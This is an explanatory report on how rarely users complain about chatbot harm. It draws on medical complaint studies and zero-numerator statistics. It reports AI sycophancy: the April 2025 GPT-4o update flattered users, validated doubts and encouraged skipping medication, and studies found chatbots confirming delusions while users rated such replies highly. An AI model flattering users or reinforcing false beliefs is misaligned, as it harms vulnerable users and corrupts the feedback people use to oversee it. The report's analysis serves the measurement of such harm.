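Bismark and colleagues compared 398 people who had complained with 847 injured patients who had not. The odds of complaining were about 80% lower for elderly patients, and about 70% lower for patients of Pacific ethnicity and for those from the most deprived areas.

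A second New Zealand study suggests that making it easy to complain may not help much. The country has a public insurer that compensates people for medical injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and few claimants use a lawyer. In *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006) found that only 2.9% to 4.8% of the injuries that qualified for compensation had led to a claim, depending on who judged eligibility. They regard this as a lower bound, partly because claims were unusually low that year.

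The rate was similar in New York, where patients had to allege malpractice. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), reporting on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, matched the records of about 31,000 hospital patients with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight had filed claims, a weighted rate of about 1.5%.

Bismark and colleagues suggest that many patients don't know that their care injured them, because an injury can look like the progress of the illness. This fits what Felstiner and colleagues suspected, that easier access does little for people who haven't recognised an injury. Older people, people in deprived areas, and Māori and Pacific patients were also less likely to claim, so the gaps in the complaints data also appeared in a claims system with few obvious barriers.

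The two New Zealand studies covered injuries from the same hospitals in the same year but found opposite patterns for deaths. The odds of a complaint to the Commissioner were 18 times as high after a death as after a temporary injury. But death was one of the strongest predictors of *not* claiming compensation, probably because the insurer pays relatively little for it. People use a channel when it offers something they want, so a chatbot company whose complaint form leads to a refund should expect mostly complaints about money.

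Dividing total complaints by total harms can overstate the probability that a harm is reported, because some complaints are about other things. In the New York study, Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries statewide and counted 3,570 claims, which would suggest that about 13% of negligent injuries led to a claim. But most of the claims in their sample were not for injuries that the reviewers judged negligent, and matching each claim to an injury brought the figure down to 1.5%. A chatbot company that included complaints about billing or lost files in its total would overstate its reporting probability in the same way.

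Fraud is another harm that people may be ashamed to admit. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission and found that victims had complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. That figure includes complaints to the seller or the victim's bank, which a regulator might not see.

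Which communities complain depends on how researchers do the counting. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used law enforcement cases to compare the people who had complained with the known victims, and found much lower complaint rates in heavily minority areas. In a separate study of millions of complaints, Raval measured complaints per head of population instead, and there more heavily Black communities had *higher* rates. Both results can be true. Complaints per head depend on how much fraud there is as well as on how readily victims complain, so a community can send more complaints than its neighbours while a larger share of its victims stay silent. (Neighbourhoods also differ in how readily residents report problems to city services.)

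A better form may not close these gaps. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) reports that complaints rose 28% after the FTC redesigned its website to make complaining easier. The increase differed relatively little between demographic groups. If every group's complaints rise by roughly the same proportion, the groups that complained least will still complain least.

### What the public record of chatbot harm leaves out

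Outside the companies, the main records of harm from chatbots are incident databases, which depend on news coverage, and complaints to regulators. Both have the biases seen in medicine, and publicity biases them further.

The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page lists four incidents. Two are the deaths of Adam Raine, who was 16, and Sophie Rottenberg. Another concerns OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, and the fourth concerns thousands of chatbots that promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualisation of minors. None of the four is about an individual who survived. Other cases appear under other headings in the database, but the pattern on this page fits the bias towards dramatic events that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

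Access to the press also affects which cases enter the database. Raine's parents filed a lawsuit, which reporters could cover, and Rottenberg's mother published an essay in *The New York Times*. A family with no lawyer or media contacts could suffer the same loss and never appear in the database.

Databases like this can also produce absurd totals. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search this database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their count was two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two general news stories, one of them about OpenAI's disclosure of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A company that publishes an honest estimate looks thousands of times more dangerous on such a count than a competitor that publishes nothing.

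People can complain to a regulator without a journalist taking an interest, but very few do. Gizmodo asked the FTC for complaints about ChatGPT from the year up to summer 2025 and received 93. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as trouble cancelling a subscription or scams on fake ChatGPT sites. In the selection Gizmodo published, at least six describe psychological harm. The FTC had removed identifying details, so nobody could check the complaints.

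ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If 18% of them were in the United States, the share that Mengesha and colleagues use, the FTC received one complaint a year for every 1.4 million American users. At OpenAI's later figure of 0.07%, about 88,000 Americans a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no good estimate of how many of them ChatGPT made worse. If it made one in a hundred worse, that would be about 880 people in one week, compared with the 93 complaints the FTC received on all subjects in a year.

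One of the 93 came from a mother in Utah. She said that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was in a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for it. Unless somebody passed her complaint on, OpenAI's count would not include it.

### When complaints do track harm

There is good reason to treat complaints as a measure of safety. In New Zealand, serious, preventable injuries were about ten times as likely to lead to a complaint as injuries in general. Bismark and colleagues conclude that complaints are a potentially valuable "window" on serious threats to patients. *An Analysis of Complaints*, a study of two hospital ear, nose and throat departments, cites earlier research in which complaints about care correlated with the rate of surgical complications and were directly linked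 to malpractice lawsuits.

At first sight this is hard to square with a reporting probability of a few per cent. But low reporting doesn't spoil a comparison if it is equally low on both sides. Surgeons in the same department treat similar patients, who would all complain to the same office. If 2% of harms lead to a complaint whoever operates, a surgeon who causes three times as many harms will still draw about three times as many complaints, given enough operations. (A surgeon's manner affects complaints as well, so the match won't be perfect.)

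A chatbot company can compare two versions of its model by assigning users to them at random and giving everyone the same complaint form. If one version draws 60 complaints and the other draws 20, the first is probably worse, even if nobody knows how likely harmed users are to complain. The comparison fails if one version is mainly for users in crisis. It also fails if neither version draws any complaints, so it can't tell an operator what an absence of complaints means.

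Complaints can also increase without more harm occurring. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but the individual cases behind them rose only from one to three. Most of the other entries were repeat coverage of the same events or articles about the risk in general.

Rules have a similar effect. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes an increase in reports to the European drug safety database after a change in the law took effect in 2012. The increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions. Someone who saw only the total might have thought medicines were becoming more dangerous.

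Such a surge can be late evidence that the earlier low count was wrong, because publicity can help people recognise harms that they had put down to something else. It can also be noise. An operator can partly tell the two apart by recording when each harm happened as well as when the report arrived. If a news story in May brings in 40 first-hand accounts of harm from the previous winter, the winter was less safe than it looked. The operator would learn very little about its other users from 40 messages about the case in the news.

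### Choosing a plausible range

Many people don't complain even when they believe that something has gone wrong. The Norwegian survey *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* includes 1,116 people who thought they had experienced an adverse event in medical care. Only about 41% of them had considered complaining, 28% had complained orally and 11% in writing.

The measured rates fall into a rough pattern:

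| Study | How researchers learned of the harm | Who could report, and how | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell and Shakir | Intensive monitoring | Mainly professionals, to drug safety schemes | 6% (median) |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Record review | Mainly hospital staff, to the hospital's own system | 14% |
| Bismark and colleagues, complaints | Record review | Patients, to an ombudsman | 0.4%; 4% if serious and preventable |
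| Bismark and colleagues, claims | Record review | Patients, to a no-fault insurer | 2.9–4.8% |
| Localio and colleagues | Record review | Patients, through a malpractice claim | 1.5% |
| *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* | Patients' own accounts | Patients, by complaining | 28% orally, 11% in writing |
| Anderson | Victims' own accounts | Victims, to anyone beyond family and friends | 45% |

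The reporting rate was below 5% when researchers identified the harm themselves and patients had to report it. It was between 11% and 45% when researchers asked people about harms those people already knew of. The reporting channels and countries also differed, so recognising the harm can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part of it. A monitoring team therefore first needs to decide whether its users would recognise the harm.

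The 94% under-reporting figure from drug safety describes mainly professionals. A doctor sees many patients and may notice when a third person on the same drug develops the same rash. Doctors also know, at least in principle, that a reporting scheme exists, and they reveal nothing about themselves when they use it. A user in crisis has none of these advantages, so users probably report a smaller share of slow or confusing harms than professionals do.

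It could be higher for a sudden and obvious harm. A doctor has other patients waiting and little personal stake in the report, whereas the injured person may be furious. That would fit the finding that New Zealand patients were far more likely to complain after severe injuries, while American hospital staff reported severe and minor harms at about the same rate.

For worsening delusions among users of the support chatbot, the closest comparisons are the New Zealand and New York studies, where patients had to report the injury themselves and could easily mistake it for their illness. Those estimates run from 0.4% to 4.8%. A team might reasonably use 5% as its high figure and 0.1% as its low one. The low figure should be below 0.4% because the New Zealand study excluded psychiatric admissions, and people in psychosis are presumably less likely to complain than the average hospital patient.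 At those rates, 100 harmed users would produce between 0.1 and 5 complaints.

The right range depends on the harm. If the chatbot sent a user's private messages to her employer, she would know at once what had happened and whom to blame, so the last two rows of the table would be a better guide.

The team should then compare its worksheet result with this range. The invented pass rates for users in crisis gave a result of about 2%, which is within the range. If a worksheet gives 30% for a harm that users would struggle to recognise, at least one of its pass rates is probably too high, and the team should look for evidence before relying on the result.

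It should also write the range down before it looks at the complaint count. After a month without complaints, people can easily persuade themselves that users would have reported any harm, and assuming a high reporting probability makes that month look safe.

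## Check whether user ratings point the wrong way

A company that receives hardly any complaints may still have millions of ratings, because users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a second without finding a form or explaining anything. Ratings therefore avoid most of the losses at the later steps of the worksheet, but not at the early ones. A user who hasn't noticed that the support chatbot is harming her has no reason to press thumbs-down. If she enjoyed the answer that harmed her, she may press thumbs-up, and that answer is then counted in the product's favour.

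### How ratings train and test a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses ratings at two stages, the first of which is training. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers also commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

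In the second stage, OpenAI runs an A/B test shortly before a release. It gives a small number of users the new model and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users choose when they see both side by side, and how much people use the product.

User ratings can be used both to train a model and to test it. If users tend to like a certain harmful answer, training on their ratings makes that answer more common, and a test based on their ratings scores the result as an improvement.

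### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened to OpenAI with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company prepared an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

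The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to it said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few people's impressions and launched the update.

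OpenAI released the model over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

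According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, the new version won the A/B test because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's behaviour advised against releasing it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to data on what users liked than to its staff's doubts.

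Users probably did prefer the new model, as OpenAI's A/B test indicated. The mistake was to treat their preference as evidence that the model was good for them.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, reports that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. Most companies would file such messages as testimonials, and a team that read only complaints would never see them. The emails arrived before the April update, so the behaviour they described can't have started with it.

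### When users believe what the chatbot told them

The best evidence on how users rate harmful conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using the chatbot Claude. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those where Claude confirms a user's belief that his family is spying on him, calls a user's partner "toxic", or writes romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

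They used software to analyse about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most technical work, leaving about 110,000. A more capable model then graded each of these from none to severe for the three kinds of distortion. It also graded four risk factors, including the user's vulnerability.

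To check the model's grading, a person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full grading would have marked as moderate or severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

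The ratings came from a different sample, of 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025 in which the user gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the same was true for values and for actions.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average, but those who had acted against their own values, or accepted a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, gave ratings well below average.

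Summaries of the December conversations suggest why. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and they thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Other users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them. They often regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me".

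Both groups had been harmed, but only the second knew it. Someone who sends a bad message soon finds out, because the other person is hurt or stops replying, but someone who adopts a false belief may not be corrected. If they ask the chatbot, it may confirm the belief again. A rating reflects how the user saw the conversation at the time, so a thumbs-up from a user in psychosis who has lost insight into their illness is no evidence that the conversation was safe.

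The difference in ratings is partly a product of the method. The software often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising, and people who regretted a message but never returned to say so would be missing from it. It identified false beliefs partly by statements of agreement, which probably go with high ratings. The study therefore doesn't show that users generally give low ratings for one kind of harm and high ratings for the other. It does show that users can give a thumbs-up to a conversation that contains visible signs of them adopting a false belief.

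Sharma and colleagues add other cautions. People who choose to rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't be tied to one answer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested the software for detecting actual distortion on only a handful of real examples, and they found no real example of a distorted value judgement to test it on.

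The result for conversations that only had the *potential* to distort needs even more caution, because some of them were probably helpful. In a related test, an overwhelmed user asked the chatbot to decide for them, and it told them to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The researchers' software counted this answer as disempowering, though many people would call it good advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

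That test checked whether a preference model would correct the problem. The researchers had Claude invent 3,600 conversations that might tempt a chatbot into a distorting answer, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude then wrote up to 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best. If the model had penalised distorting answers, their share among the chosen answers should have fallen as it had more alternatives to choose from, but it barely changed. The preference model did not favour distorting answers as strongly as raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't remove them either.

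The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over roughly the same period, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated sample. Claude may have become better at most tasks while this problem grew, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Either way, the approval rate alone would have suggested to a manager that the product was improving.

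### How people rate flattery in experiments

Sharma and colleagues could not show users a different answer to the same question, as researchers can in an experiment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person in each dilemma was in the wrong. Some participants read a reply that endorsed the person's behaviour, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

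Across the three experiments, participants who received the flattering version rated themselves 25% to 62% higher on being in the right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% to 28% lower. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75% of participants in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% in the flattering condition.

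Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a company that replaced its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a question about honesty might get the same misleading result.

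In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, yet it changed their judgement of the conflict just as much.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a reply that told people they were wrong, not a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to create. They also designed the experiments to keep the risk to participants low, and an argument with a friend is much less serious than a suicidal crisis. The experiments do show that people can prefer an answer that makes their judgement worse, even when they have no particular vulnerability.

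### What training on ratings does to complaints

If users reward harms they can't see, training on their ratings can also make a complaint count less informative. Suppose the support chatbot causes 200 harms a month. Users recognise 100 of these and report 20% of them, on average. They don't recognise the other 100 and report only 0.2% of those. The company should expect about 20 complaints a month. It then trains the chatbot on ratings, which removes 90 of the recognised harms but doubles the unrecognised ones to 200.

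| | Recognised harms | Unrecognised harms | Total harms | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 20.2 |
| After training | 10 | 200 | 210 | 2.4 |

Complaints fall by almost 90% while the number of harms rises slightly. The figures are invented, but this can happen whenever users give bad ratings for the faults they notice and good ratings to some responses whose faults they miss. A fall in complaints after training on user ratings is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same fall after a change such as a clinician rewriting the chatbot's advice on medication. The company should re-estimate its reporting probability after the training instead of reusing the old estimate.

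### Why the public caught the GPT-4o fault

Complaints did work in April 2025. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that users' social media posts were essential to exposing the fault. The posts included examples of ChatGPT encouraging users to stop taking their medication and agreeing that the earth is flat. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the posts contributed. Still, the company's own tests had missed the problem, and it completed a full rollback about five days after release.

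Dai and colleagues note that this fault was unusually suited to social media. It seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and the results were often funny or outrageous. Anyone could produce an example, and some people typed in absurd or dangerous prompts to see what would happen. Many of the people warning about the fault had therefore not been harmed by it. The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare the new model with the previous week's.

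Altman called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", according to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). Healthy users talk freely about what annoys them, so complaints protect vulnerable users best when the fault that harms them also annoys everyone else.

A delusion that deepens over six weeks of private conversation has almost none of these features. It affects few people, and the person affected is more likely to be delighted than annoyed. There may be no single reply that would look shocking in a screenshot. A stranger can't easily reproduce the delusion, since it may depend on weeks of earlier messages. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. By late November 2025, seven months after the rollback, the *New York Times* had identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations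 with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters brought these cases to light, and the count doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis.

### Comparing ratings with an independent judgement

A company can check whether its own user ratings fail to reflect harm. Reviewers read a set of user-rated conversations without seeing the ratings and judge whether each one was harmful. The company then compares the share of thumbs-up in the harmful conversations with the share in the rest.

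The comparison needs a fair number of harmful conversations. With 100 of them and a thumbs-up rate of around 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If one rated conversation in 200 is harmful, finding 100 means reviewing about 20,000. Most companies would therefore need software to flag likely cases and clinicians to check them.

The team should run the comparison separately for each kind of harm because, judging by the Claude data, an average could hide opposite results. If users mark down conversations in which the chatbot gave them a regrettable message to send, a fall in ratings is a useful warning of that harm. If conversations that fed a delusion are rated as highly as other conversations, or higher, the company should not count good ratings as evidence that the chatbot isn't feeding delusions. Thumbs-down ratings are worth reading in either case because, as OpenAI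 notes, they usually mean something went wrong.

When few users are harmed, the overall score can change too little for a manager to notice, even if all of them give a bad rating. If 100 of the support chatbot's 20,000 users were harmed and every one of them pressed thumbs-down, while 80% of the others pressed thumbs-up, the approval rate would be 79.6% instead of 80%. If 90% of the harmed users pressed thumbs-up, it would be 80.05%.

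Praise deserves some of the same attention. If a user writes that the chatbot understands them better than any person does, someone should read the conversation behind that message, with the user's permission, before the marketing team quotes it.

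## Calculate what zero complaints rule out

A team that has written down a range for the reporting probability can calculate how much harm could occur without any complaints. The calculation uses exposure (N), the harm rate (h) and the reporting probability (r) from the reporting identity. Here, "no complaints" means no reports of any kind, from users or anyone else.

### The chance of receiving none

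The chance that the support chatbot harms a particular user and that somebody reports it is h × r, so the chance of no report about her is 1 − hr. If the N users are independent of one another, the chance of no reports about any of them is (1 − hr)^N. When hr is small, this is almost exactly

**chance of no complaints = exp(−N·h·r)**

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. N·h·r is the expected number of reports. For the chatbots in the first example, 0.2 expected reports a month means no reports in 82% of months, while 20 means that the chance of an empty month is about two in a billion.

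The formula is valid only if every user in N has had time to come to harm and any report has had time to arrive. Someone who signed up last week can't yet have had a delusion deepen over six weeks, so a company that includes last week's new users in N will treat their silence as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

The assumption that complaints are independent can also fail, because they often arrive in clusters, for example when a support group encourages its members to write in. If complaints came only in batches of ten, an operator expecting three complaints would be expecting an average of 0.3 batches. The chance of receiving none would then be 74%, compared with 5% if complaints were independent.

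Users can differ in h and r, but r has to be an average over harms, not over users. In the earlier case, users in crisis are ten times as likely to come to harm and one-tenth as likely to report it. Suppose they make up a tenth of all users and report 1% of harms, while the others report 10%. A survey asking everyone "would you tell us?" would put r at 9.1%, if people answered accurately. But more than half of the harms happen to the users in crisis, so only 5.3% of harms produce a report.

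Complaints about harm the product didn't cause also lower the chance of receiving none. They lower it by the same factor whether the product is safe or harmful, so you can leave them out of the formula when comparing the two cases.

### The rule of three

How high could the harm rate be before an empty inbox became surprising? Statisticians conventionally draw the line where the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5%. Setting exp(−N·h·r) equal to 0.05 makes N·h·r equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is 3.00 to two decimal places. Therefore

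**95% upper limit on h ≈ 3 ÷ (N·r)**

If r is 1, meaning every harm comes to light, the limit is 3/N. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell their main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A contrast agent that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The upper limit is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. So 167 patients are too few to tell whether the new agent is much safer or much more dangerous than the old one.

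In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of keyhole operations. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

Surgeons can use the simple version of this calculation for deaths during an operation, because they would almost certainly notice one. For less obvious harms, detection matters as much as the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool studies, recommends that when a study reports no adverse effects, readers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

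European drug regulation makes the same distinction. The European Commission's guideline on product information for medicines applies the rule of three to a side effect that has come up in spontaneous reports but never in a trial. Companies may count only people in studies that could have detected the side effect, for example through long enough follow-up. If none of 3,600 such people had it, the upper limit on its frequency is 1 in 1,200. Like the FDA, the Commission warns against using spontaneous reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. It also tells companies not to claim in the side-effects section that a particular reaction is absent.

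In the corrected formula, N·r plays the part of those 3,600 people. It is the number of users whose harm would have come to light if they had been harmed. Suppose that 200,000 people in distress use the support chatbot over a year, and the company receives no complaints:

| Reporting probability | Users whose harm would have come to light | Upper limit on the harm rate | Upper limit on people harmed |
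|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 1 in 67 | 3,000 |

The middle row uses the median reporting rate from the drug safety studies. In the last row, 200,000 users provide about as much information as 200 patients in a trial where doctors catch every reaction, so the company knows little more about its chatbot than the radiologists knew about the new contrast agent. If the reporting rate for worsening delusions is between 0.1% and 5%, as suggested earlier, the upper limit is between 60 and 3,000 people.

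The last row means that if the chatbot had harmed 3,000 people, the company would still have had a 5% chance of receiving no complaints. The 3,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot harmed that many people, or that it probably harmed anyone.

The limit can also be far above rates that would already be worrying. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a drug whose developer followed 6,000 patients for six months each and saw no liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper limit is one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, the trials have ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal one, and a drug that multiplied the risk by fifty could still have produced no cases.

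Winkler and colleagues object to using the upper limit as a cautious substitute for an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that limit made the risk to the child look smaller, because it put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under the false-positive rate that the researchers thought most reasonable.

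A chatbot company could make a similar mistake when deciding whether to close the service. If it assumes the worst about harm from the chatbot but uses a best guess for what would happen to users without it, the comparison will favour closing. The upper limit is useful for checking a claim such as "our record shows that fewer than 1 in 10,000 users come to harm", but choosing between two options requires an estimate for each.

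### How far silence should change someone's mind

Another way to measure the evidence is to compare two hypotheses. Suppose the chatbot harms either 1 or 20 in every 100,000 users, which means 2 or 40 people among the 200,000. The likelihood ratio is the chance of no complaints under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second. A ratio of 1 means the absence of complaints doesn't favor either hypothesis.

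If r is 0.06, the company should expect 0.12 complaints under the safer hypothesis and 2.4 under the more harmful one. The chances of receiving none are 89% and 9%, so zero complaints favour the safer hypothesis by about 9.8 to 1. If r is 0.005, the expected numbers are 0.01 and 0.2, the chances of receiving none are 99% and 82%, and the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds gives the updated odds. A manager who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should become 91% confident in the safer one if r is 0.06, but only 55% confident if r is 0.005. If an earlier version of the chatbot had done a lot of harm, she might have started at 4 to 1 in favour of the more harmful hypothesis. A year without complaints would then make her only about 71% confident in the safer hypothesis, even with the higher r.

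Starting beliefs matter more when there is little data. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. The answer also varies a great deal among the starting assumptions that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance. Two managers at a company with a small N·r could therefore see the same absence of complaints and reasonably disagree about safety, because their conclusions would depend mostly on what they believed beforehand.

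### Doubt about the channel

The calculations so far use a single known value of r. But a company may not know whether its reporting channel works at all for a particular harm, since messages may go unread or users may not recognise the harm.

Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12. The average is still 0.06, but the evidence is much weaker:

| Reporting probability | Chance of no complaints, 1 harm per 100,000 | Chance of no complaints, 20 harms per 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
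|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 89% | 9% | 9.8 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0 or 0.12, equally likely | 89% | 50% | 1.8 |

Under the more harmful hypothesis, a working channel would almost certainly have produced a complaint, but there is a 50% chance that the channel is dead and would have produced none whatever happened. The chance of silence is therefore at least 50% under the more harmful hypothesis and at most 100% under the safer one, so the ratio can't exceed 2, however many users there are. In general, if the channel has a chance d of being dead, the ratio can't exceed 1/d. Even a 10% chance of a dead channel lowers the ratio in this example from 9.8 to about 5.5, if the average r stays at 0.06.

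Silence from more users can be weaker evidence of safety. With 2 million users instead of 200,000, a working channel would probably have brought in a complaint even if the chatbot were the safer kind. Continued silence is then evidence that the channel is dead, and almost no evidence of safety. The ratio falls to 1.1, and a manager who began with even odds on whether the channel worked and whether the chatbot was the safer kind should be about 96% sure that the channel is dead.

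The rule of three can't set a limit if there is a 5% or greater chance that the complaint channel doesn't work. The rule depends on finding a harm rate at which zero complaints would have less than a 5% chance, but a channel that doesn't work produces zero complaints at any harm rate. An operator who is only 90% sure that its channel works for delusions therefore can't use the silence to set any 95% limit on them.

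Putting the average of the worksheet's range for r into the formula will always exaggerate the evidence against a given harm rate, because low values of r increase the chance of silence more than high values reduce it. It is safer to calculate the chance of silence for several values of r and average those chances, weighting each by how plausible that value of r is.

### When the worst harms are the least reported

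A single value of r also leaves out differences in how often users report each kind of harm. Suppose that users report 10% of mild harms, such as a bad night after an upsetting reply, but only 0.1% of severe ones, such as a psychotic episode. If there are no complaints, we can conclude at the 95% level only that 0.1 times the number of mild harms plus 0.001 times the number of severe ones is at most about 3. That allows up to about 30 mild harms if there were no severe ones, or up to about 3,000 severe harms if there were no mild ones.

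A company might avoid this problem by assuming that nine harms in ten are mild. The average r is then about 9%, and the upper limit is 33 harms, of which about three are severe. But the figure of three depends on the assumed mix. If one chatbot caused two mild and two severe harms, and another caused two mild and 200 severe harms, zero complaints would be only 1.2 times as likely for the first as for the second.

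Zero complaints can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 users have a history of psychosis, and that r for them is 0.001. If the chatbot harmed all 1,000, the company should expect one complaint, and there would be a 37% chance of none. Zero complaints therefore wouldn't rule out harm to everyone in the group. A team should use the number of people at risk of a particular harm as N, and do a separate calculation for each group it would be alarmed to find harmed.

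### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* when somebody treats silence as proof of safety. It is also the title of a short medical article in which the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) mainly criticised clinical trials that were too small. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference between the treatments if one existed. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

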